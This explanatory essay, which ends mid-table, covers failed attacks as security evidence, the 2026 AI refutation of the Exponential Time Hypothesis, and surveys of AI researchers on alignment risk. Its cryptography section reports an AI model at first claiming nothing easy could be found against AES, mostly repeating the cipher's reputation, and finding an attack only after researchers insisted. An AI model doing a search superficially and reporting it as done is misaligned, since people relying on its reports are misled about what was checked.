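Failed attacks are good evidence when the attackers would probably have succeeded against a flawed system. That depends partly on how much effort they made, and the length of a review is a poor measure of effort. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years in a later NIST competition. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), an AI model found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The estimated work to recover a key from the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to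 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) notes that the smallest is only a challenge version that no working system uses. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would weaken HAWK if anyone could find it efficiently, but two years of review had not settled whether anyone could.

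A failed search for attacks also means little unless it was a real attempt. Anthropic's researchers asked the same model to improve on known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which dates from 2001. In the first runs, the model reported that there was nothing easy to find, because "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". After the researchers insisted, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. If they had stopped after the first runs, the failure would have been very weak evidence that AES is secure, since the model had mostly repeated the cipher's reputation. The Nimrod's reviewers made a similar mistake when they took 30 years of flying as a reason not to look closely.

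The new attack affects only a weakened form of AES with seven of its ten rounds of scrambling, and even then it needs an impossible amount of data. Cryptographers attack weakened forms because progress on them gives a rough idea of the safety margin. Feynman similarly said of the Shuttle that near failures should appear before a disaster. But the margin applies only to attacks related to those already known. SIKE's estimated margin was huge until a different kind of attack appeared.

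How much a failed attack counts as evidence depends on the attackers' skill as well as their effort, and the relevant skill may lie outside the field. The theorem used to break SIKE had been in print for 14 years when Jao and De Feo introduced their scheme. The person directing the work on HAWK was not an expert in lattice cryptography, so AI may be making rare skills much more widely available. If so, failed attacks by a few human specialists are weaker evidence than they seemed. A documented failure by a capable AI system would be useful evidence if people could check how much effort went into the attack. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve.

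Incentives affect both who looks for breaks and what they publish. The SIKE team offered cash prizes for solving reduced versions of its problem, and academic cryptographers gain a reputation by breaking famous schemes. A criminal or an intelligence agency gains more by keeping a break secret, so "nobody has broken it" can only mean that nobody has reported a break. Researchers who propose a machine-learning defence have an incentive not to find a break, because they need the defence to work in order to publish it, and they decide when to stop attacking it.

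Even good attackers can do little without access to the system they are testing. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, and they publish designs so that others can attack them with that knowledge. All 13 teams in the 2020 re-test had released their source code or supplied it on request. If a company hides how a product works, or lets outsiders test it for only a few days, the outsiders' failure to break it is much weaker evidence that it is secure.

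Reports of successful attacks need checking too. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, by fprox, recounts how, in August 2026, researchers refuted a paper that appeared to undermine lattice-based codes. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on such codes, found by unreleased models. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems, and an MIT cryptographer quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) said it would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". NIST's current standards still hold, according to Jungco's *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (2026). But the result supports NIST's decision to adopt a second standard with a different basis.

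The attackers should also be independent of the designers and of one another. Suppose that five teams each have a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw. If they work independently, all five will miss it about 3 percent of the time. If they share methods and assumptions, so that they all find it or all miss it, they will miss it half the time, and five failures are no stronger evidence than one. The analysts of the Needham-Schroeder protocol shared an assumption about honest users, and the original tests of seven image defences failed for the same reason as one another. Castryck and Decru, who broke SIKE, were not members of the team that designed it.

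Independent re-tests of machine-learning defences are scarce. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three described here, and Florian Tramèr of two. The results are reliable because a successful attack is easy to check, whoever finds it. But if so much of the work depends on a few people, some defences probably remain unbroken only because none of those people has attacked them.

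## The Exponential Time Hypothesis: a shared belief refuted in 2026

Theoretical computer scientists, like cryptographers, treat failed attempts as evidence, and they have relied on such evidence for broader claims about computation. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Theorists widely believed ETH and built a large body of work on it, though they treated it as an unproved assumption. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that it was false.

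### 3-SAT and the hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a logical formula is true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x or y or not z". Checking one setting is quick, but there are 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

Methods faster than trying every setting have existed for decades. Williams's lecture slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from about 2014, list a 1997 algorithm that needs roughly 2^(n − n/k) steps for n variables when each clause has at most k of them. For 3-SAT this is 2^(2n/3), or about 10²⁰ steps for 100 variables. Each extra variable multiplies the work by about 1.6 instead of 2, but the growth is still exponential.

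Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Under a stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k such that no algorithm can solve satisfiability with clauses of length k in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Any saving in the exponent over brute force therefore approaches zero as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH, so a refutation of ETH also refutes SETH.

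Both are stronger claims than the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. If 3-SAT took 2^√n steps, for example, ETH would be false, but 3-SAT would still be outside P.

### What the belief rested on

Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, wrote down his reasons about two years before the refutation but published them there only afterwards, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His first reason was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which he said was worth noting but was not mathematical evidence. For P ≠ NP, he found another reason more compelling. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, so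 the conjecture fails only if all of those problems are easy. He wished that a similar theorem supported ETH but doubted that one was possible, and wrote that the rest was just his opinion.

ETH and SETH also offered a reason why many problems had resisted faster algorithms. In *A Fine-Grained Approach to Algorithms and Complexity*, Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a leading researcher on such questions, described important problems from many areas whose best algorithms were simple, often brute-force methods, with "No improvements in many decades". Suppose someone has n lists of zeros and ones and wants to know whether there are two that never both have a one in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. Williams showed that a substantially faster method would lead to a faster algorithm for satisfiability and so refute SETH. Similar arguments linked many other long-unimproved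 problems to satisfiability.

Boaz Barak, then at Microsoft Research, defended this kind of reasoning in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012). He argued that theorists can hardly test unproved conjectures by experiment, so they have to imagine the simplest world in which a conjecture is true and the simplest in which it is false, and ask which fits existing knowledge more naturally. The method is sensible, but applying it to ETH partly counted the same evidence twice. If every researcher lacked the same idea, they would have failed on all the connected problems whether or not the hypothesis was true.

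The belief may also have discouraged people from looking for a refutation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students might spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard discussed a different conjecture in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, and said that mathematicians' belief in that conjecture had probably limited their progress.

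But Ryan Williams, a leading theorist, had been trying to break SETH for years. He told an audience, "I believe SETH is false", and called this a minority opinion. His slides describe his attempts from 2003 to 2013 and mark several of them "FAILED!". One failure led to a faster algorithm for a different satisfiability problem, which in turn led to the solution of a notorious open question about circuits. Another led to a faster way of finding shortest paths. Because the field listened to a dissenter and benefited from his work, this is a poor example of experts closing a question too early.

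### Polls and published odds

Gasarch polled computer scientists and others about P versus NP three times. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, 2019) reports the results of the third poll.

| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP, all respondents | P ≠ NP, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 88% |

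Among people who took a side, opinion hardly changed between 2002 and 2019. The third column seems to show a growing consensus because another 22 percent answered "don't know" in 2002, while every answer in 2019 was recorded as yes or no. The 2019 poll used an online form with yes and no boxes. Gasarch suspected that the form had discouraged unusual answers, though he also thought the field had matured.

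He separated out the respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem. Of these experts, 99 percent believed P ≠ NP, compared with 87 percent of the others. The gap was much wider on whether randomness adds power to fast computation. Among the experts, 98 percent thought it does not, but only 60 percent of the others agreed.

None of the three polls included a question about ETH or SETH. In 2019 Paul Beame, one of the respondents, pointed out that the field had "a lot riding on SETH" and that it could plausibly be false even if P ≠ NP. He suggested adding a question about it to the next poll. The evidence that most theorists believed ETH is therefore testimony from people in the field, and nobody knows how large the majority was or how confident they were.

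Williams expressed his own beliefs as probabilities in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2018). He warned, in a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, that the numbers were not rigorous and that the comparison between problems mattered more. Fortnow discussed three of them in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018). Williams gave P = NP a 20 percent chance, which Fortnow considered "nearly 20% too high". Williams also gave even odds that two classes of simple circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, have the same power, and an 80 percent chance that NEXP = coNEXP, which would mean, roughly, that every easily described logical truth has a short proof. Fortnow found that hard to fathom. He replied to doubters like Williams that complexity theory had produced no surprise on the scale of its early ones since the early 1990s, and that they were picking out the few results that had defied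 expectations.

### The refutation

OpenAI announced its result on 26 October 2026. As Fortnow explained two days later in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, it takes time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The first factor is only a power of the formula's size. The exponent in the second is n times log log n / √log n, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exponent therefore eventually drops below cn, however small the positive constant c in the hypothesis is.

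The fraction drops extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and reaches one half only when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates from the paper's own settings that the version of the method that achieves this bound is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. It can therefore differ from brute force only on formulas too large for any computer to store.

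For the same reason, practical experience was no help in judging ETH. The hypothesis described what happens as formulas grow without limit, so decades of running programs on real formulas would have looked the same whether it was true or false. If someone took "ETH is true" to mean that nobody will solve large, difficult formulas quickly in practice, this algorithm doesn't show they were wrong.

Other proofs followed quickly. Anthropic released its own paper, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted versions that gave up some speed for a simpler argument. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an elementary, self-contained 18-page refutation. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own, although they had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore constructions.

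Opinion changed almost as fast. One day after the announcement, the mathematician John D. Cook published a post called *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The next day Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". He was relying on indirect evidence, but anyone with the training could check the proof itself. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Williams, the best-known doubter of its stronger form, to verify and study the proof.

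### What a proof checker guarantees

A correct proof is the strongest possible direct evidence for a mathematical claim. People usually check proofs by reading them, and they sometimes miss errors. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a supposed proof that satisfiability needs exponential time and that P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Specialists rejected the argument even though most theorists agreed with its conclusion that P ≠ NP.

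OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The author first states the claim formally, with exact definitions of a formula, an algorithm and its running time. The checker then accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* compares this to checking a calculation with a calculator. Fatigue and the author's reputation don't affect the result.

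The Lean proof establishes that the formal statement is true. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to confirm that this statement means what they think it means. For instance, a definition of running time that failed to count some of the steps could make a trivial result look like a breakthrough. Szeider read the Lean statement for this reason and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with a bound slightly weaker than the paper's but still strong enough to refute ETH. Checking the statement was much less work than checking the whole proof, and outsiders could do it within a day.

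A checked proof can also make experts confident that a claim is true well before they can explain why. Earlier in October OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns systems of equations in which each equation links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some systems almost all the equations can hold together, and in others almost none can. The conjecture says that telling these two kinds of system apart is as hard as any problem in NP. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that apparently no human yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, described its central construction as "some alien craziness".

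### Scoring the theorists

Several other long-standing questions were settled in the same few weeks. Anthropic found slightly faster algorithms for two problems that theorists had thought could not be improved in this way. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could substantially beat n² steps, but the new one takes about n^1.9992. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the time for whole-number distances fell from n³ to about n^2.9995. OpenAI proved that L = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. In November, AI proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made in 2009, which rules out one possible class of large quantum speedups.

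| Claim | Opinion on record | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | Widely believed, according to Gasarch | False |
| SETH | Williams thought it false, a minority view | False |
| No much faster algorithm for 3SUM | Widely believed, according to Gasarch | False |
| No much faster algorithm for APSP | Widely believed, according to Gasarch | False |
| Unique Games Conjecture | No consensus in 2012, when Barak guessed it was false | True |
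| L = BPL | Gasarch wondered in 2019 whether a weaker form, L = RL, might be false | True |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Its proposers expected it to be true | True |

Gasarch scored himself one out of four on ETH, 3SUM, APSP and Unique Games. Aaronson (2026) joked in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that people should listen to him more in future, and added that most researchers had not expected the speedups to exist anyway.

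A usual way to score such beliefs is the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability:

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given to a claim, and o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. A theorist who had given ETH a 90 percent chance would score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Gasarch stated no probabilities, but if he had been 90 percent sure of each of his four, his average would be (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.61, much worse than tossing a coin. Williams must have put SETH below 50 percent when he called it false, so his score on it is below 0.25, and everyone who thought it more likely true than false scores above that.

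These scores are weak evidence about theorists' judgement in general. If four predictions made at 90 percent were independent, three or more would fail only about 0.4 percent of the time. But if the three hardness claims in Gasarch's list had to be all true or all false, the chance of all three failing would be 10 percent, which is unremarkable. The claims were certainly connected, since they all rested on failed searches by people with similar training and failed when a new kind of searcher arrived. SETH is not a further test, because refuting ETH also refutes SETH. Measuring calibration, for theorists as for AI researchers, requires many separate questions with odds recorded in advance.

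The sample also leans towards failures, because hardness beliefs like ETH can be overturned at any time but are very unlikely to be confirmed. One algorithm was enough to refute ETH, but a proof would have had to rule out every such algorithm and settle P versus NP, which few expected to happen soon. The hardness beliefs that get settled early will therefore mostly be false ones. Williams joked that his chances of being proved wrong about SETH in his lifetime were "nil". P ≠ NP, the belief that theorists held most firmly, is still open and so isn't counted in the score.

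Some theorists already reasoned this way in Gasarch's 2019 poll. He asked those who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three eminent colleagues telling them that the question had been settled, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 said they would then bet on P = NP. Fortnow replied that his bet would depend on whether the colleagues were known for proving limits or for designing algorithms.

The theorists were better at judging which conjectures were less certain than at judging how likely each was to be true. Beame thought SETH could fail even if P ≠ NP survived, and Gasarch had noticed that ETH lacked the support of the theorem that most persuaded him about P ≠ NP. On the evidence so far, the refuted claims were ones that informed people had already recognised as less well supported.

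### Results that named their assumption

After ETH was refuted, researchers could still tell which of hundreds of published results to trust, because papers had stated their results in the form "if ETH is true, then this problem needs exponential time". Such a theorem remains correct when ETH is false, but it no longer supports its conclusion. As Fortnow noted, the conclusion may still be true, and researchers can now look for other grounds for it. He called a new textbook on computational hardness by Gasarch, Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi "badly timed", but its theorems that state ETH or SETH as a condition are still valid.

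The label also lets readers work out which results the refutation affects. For example, OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Anyone can check such limits by following the stated translations between problems. By contrast, the Nimrod's safety case recorded a fire suppression system as a fact about the aircraft, so readers couldn't tell that the argument depended on something nobody had checked.

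Labeling results as conditional on ETH showed readers what the results depended on, but it did not prevent all the harm. A researcher who believed ETH had good reason to stop looking for algorithms that it ruled out, and nobody can recover that lost research. People also tend to drop conditions in conversation, where they easily shorten "optimal if ETH holds" to "optimal".

Gasarch has proposed weaker replacements. One is that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps. The new algorithm is far too slow to refute this, and the replacement would still support many hardness results, though with weaker bounds. For 3SUM he suggested n^1.5 as the new limit, at least until AI produces a faster algorithm.

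## Surveys of AI researchers: what they measure and how reliable they are

AI researchers have answered large surveys about the future of their field since 2016, whereas nobody counted how many theorists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis before AI refuted it. Many of these surveys are a form of expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting experts' judgments, usually as probabilities. Most of the questions are about when AI will reach some level of ability or how much harm it might do, and only a few are about alignment.

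### The 2023 survey of 2,778 authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues in 2022. It offered $50 for a reply and heard from 2,778 people, 15 percent of those with working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

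The alignment questions began with a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may do exactly what it was asked and still produce a result nobody wanted. Of the respondents who saw it, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems. Separately, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Only 20 percent thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

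These answers suggest that few of the researchers regarded alignment as solved in 2023, though Grace and colleagues did not ask them this directly. The answer "harder than other problems in AI" shows how a researcher ranks alignment's difficulty, but not whether they expect anyone to solve it.

The answers are three years old and predate most systems people use today. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

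### How wording changes the answer

In the best-known result of the 2023 survey, the median researcher put the risk of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5 percent. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question, each about how likely a stated cause was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered.

| Stated cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
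|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the estimate for extinction from loss of control should not be higher than the estimate for extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median is twice as high. The medians exaggerate the gap, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, but the means also differ, by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps respondents gave higher estimates when the question named a mechanism because that made a disaster easier to imagine.

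The choice of average affects the result even more than the wording does. In the first version, the median is 5 percent, but the mean is 16 percent because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A newspaper could accurately report either figure as researchers' estimate of the risk.

Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Some respondents were asked for the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and others for the probability by a fixed year. The first group's answers implied that machines able to do every task were 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) points out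 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

Readers can also misunderstand what experts were asked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that makes monthly forecasts about AI. When the institute presented the first results in *Introducing LEAP*, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and developing new cures for cancer. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that reality most resembled that scenario. An expert who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would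 have given the same answer, while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. The institute corrected the wording in its report after critics pointed this out.

### Who replies

At a response rate of 15 percent, the views of the people who didn't answer could in principle reverse almost any result. Of those who did answer, 54 percent thought alignment was very important. The share among everyone surveyed would be 8 percent if all the nonrespondents disagreed and 93 percent if they all agreed.

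In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to think the real bias is much smaller. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median risk, 5 percent, as everyone else.

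This is good evidence that the 5 percent figure did not come from worried researchers being more likely to reply. It also weakens the figure as expert testimony. Although the respondents' training in machine learning may help them judge the question, many had barely considered it.

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers to take a survey, and it analysed 4,260 replies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 percent, counting only those whose answers the team used.

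The UCL team asked respondents to write down their biggest worry about AI, then sorted the answers into categories. Malicious use accounted for 10.6 percent, misuse for 9.9 percent, misinformation for 8.8 percent, alignment and control for 4.0 percent, and existential risk for 3.4 percent. On a separate question, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives, and they criticise Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as able to predict the future. Ananya Karanam, a member of the UCL team, wrote that the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power" but in what they revealed about researchers' present concerns. In defence, Grace argues that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that even rough guesses from researchers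 disprove the claim that nobody in the field is worried.

The two surveys conflict less than this dispute suggests. A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, too, more respondents (86 percent) thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern than any other scenario. The UCL result shows what researchers worry about most. It doesn't show how many take existential risk seriously, or that the other 97 percent think alignment is solved.

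### Who counts as an expert

Estimates of extreme risk vary far more between groups than between versions of a question. The table includes a 2022 forecasting tournament, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of short-term forecasts about world events.

| Group | Year | Risk from AI | Median |
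|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors in leading AI venues | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
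| 89 people at a public talk at Harvard | March 2026 | As in the 2023 survey, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% before the talk, 60–80% after |

The rows use different definitions and dates, so they are not strictly comparable. But no plausible adjustment for wording would close the gap between less than 0.5 percent and 25 percent.

The 59 safety leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. A high median was predictable, because people rarely make a career of preventing a disaster if they consider the risk negligible. One critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people from a single intellectual circle, and the organisers replied that the answers covered a wide range of views. Both points are fair. The survey is a useful record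 of what this group believes, but the group is not a representative sample of AI researchers.

Self-selection was even stronger in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reports a poll of a Harvard audience that had come to hear Soares present the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Those who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates of the risk most. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

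A survey could count only the people who know the alignment literature. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10 percent of those contacted. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58 percent for scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63 percent for instrumental convergence (the idea that power is useful for almost any goal). Another 21 percent knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well. The paper's abstract understates familiarity with the idea by saying that only 21 percent had heard of it.

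Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety research tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. However, the correlations are weak, none stronger than 0.3, and they would also appear if people who were already worried went on to read the literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship. Field also gave participants short readings, some of them arguments about AI risk, and found no clear change in their opinions. The readings might have had more effect if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, but they were only a few pages long.

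A narrow definition of expertise therefore favors people who are worried about AI risk, while a broad one includes people who have never studied the problem. Safety researchers know the arguments better but, in Field's sample, knew slightly less about some standard machine-learning methods. Anyone who claims that experts agree about alignment has to say which group they mean, because the choice can determine the result.

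### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study differs from an ordinary survey in that participants see the group's answers and reasons and can then revise their own. They answer anonymously, which is meant to stop them from deferring to the most senior person in the group, and sharing reasons should clear up disagreements that come from misreading the question.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three such rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and included policy and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert assessed only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five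 levels of harm over the next five years.

For AI misalignment, the average probability of the worst level was about 17 percent if companies and governments carried on as usual and 9 percent if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The corresponding figures for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, were about 22 and 12 percent.

The worst level of harm in these estimates began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democratic institutions, so a severe financial loss far short of extinction would have counted. The numbers are therefore not directly comparable with the 5 percent in the 2023 survey, though they look much more alarming, given that they cover only five years. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarize beliefs rather than real-world frequencies, and acknowledge that people who volunteer for such studies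 may be more worried than their peers.

The Delphi method also makes agreement at the end harder to interpret. Experts give their first-round answers without seeing anyone else's, but by the third round they have all read the same reasons. A narrower spread may therefore mean that good arguments persuaded people or simply that people moved towards the middle. In this study, the experts still disagreed sharply after three rounds about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no history to draw on, such as misalignment.

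### How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can score an estimate of extinction risk by 2100 yet, but some forecasts about AI's abilities have already come due.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2023 survey: even odds that AI could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050 | In October 2026 AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
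| 2022 tournament: chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, 8.6% from specialists and 2.3% from superforecasters | AI reached it in July 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel: best score on a set of hard programming problems, 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version soon after the survey closed |

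The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower. Kestin and Soares note that the Olympiad result also came more than a decade earlier than forecasters on a public prediction site had predicted in 2021.

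These errors are all in the same direction, but they do not prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, and anyone who makes many forecasts will see some events happen that they gave an 8 percent chance. Mathematics and programming are also fields where a computer can check the answers, and AI has advanced especially fast in them. In the 2023 survey, the expected dates had moved later for 11 of 32 tasks since the previous year and earlier for the other 21.

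Even so, the collective forecasts changed too quickly to have been very reliable. The forecast date for machines that could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years in little more than a year. Averaging thousands of researchers' answers could not remove an error they shared, and these researchers had access to the same papers and had been surprised by the same events.

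Researchers' opinions about alignment are connected to their views on AI's abilities, although poor forecasts of ability do not imply poor judgement about alignment. In Field's survey, 42 percent of respondents agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. This view depends directly on a forecast of when such AI will arrive, and forecasts of this kind have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

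The 2022 tournament tested whether skilled forecasters could do better. Over several months, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various global risks made predictions, read one another's reasons and earned rewards for persuasive arguments. The two groups still disagreed widely about AI. When the institute later scored the questions that had resolved, neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and people's accuracy was not clearly related to how much long-term risk they saw. The superforecasters had good records on elections and wars, but they underestimated AI progress even more than the specialists did. The near-term scores don't yet show which group's view of extinction risk deserves more trust.

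The two groups may also disagree about what a given observation would mean. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, set up a pilot study because people who accepted the same measurements still drew very different conclusions from them. In the study, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters predicted what would follow from several hypothetical findings about AI's ability to do AI research.

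### Cooke's method: weighting experts by their record

An average of expert opinion usually weights everyone equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to people who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Engineers and scientists have used it to assess risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents.

Along with the questions of real interest, each expert answers about ten or more test questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers, or will soon, but the experts do not. For each quantity, the expert states a value that the truth has only a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a value that it has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into the four resulting bands in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. The method measures the mismatch as

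D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into band i and pᵢ is the share that should have. With N test questions, the statistic 2ND approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward uselessly wide ranges. The method therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

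Suppose that three experts answer ten test questions. The information scores here are invented, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each band | 2ND | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 64% |
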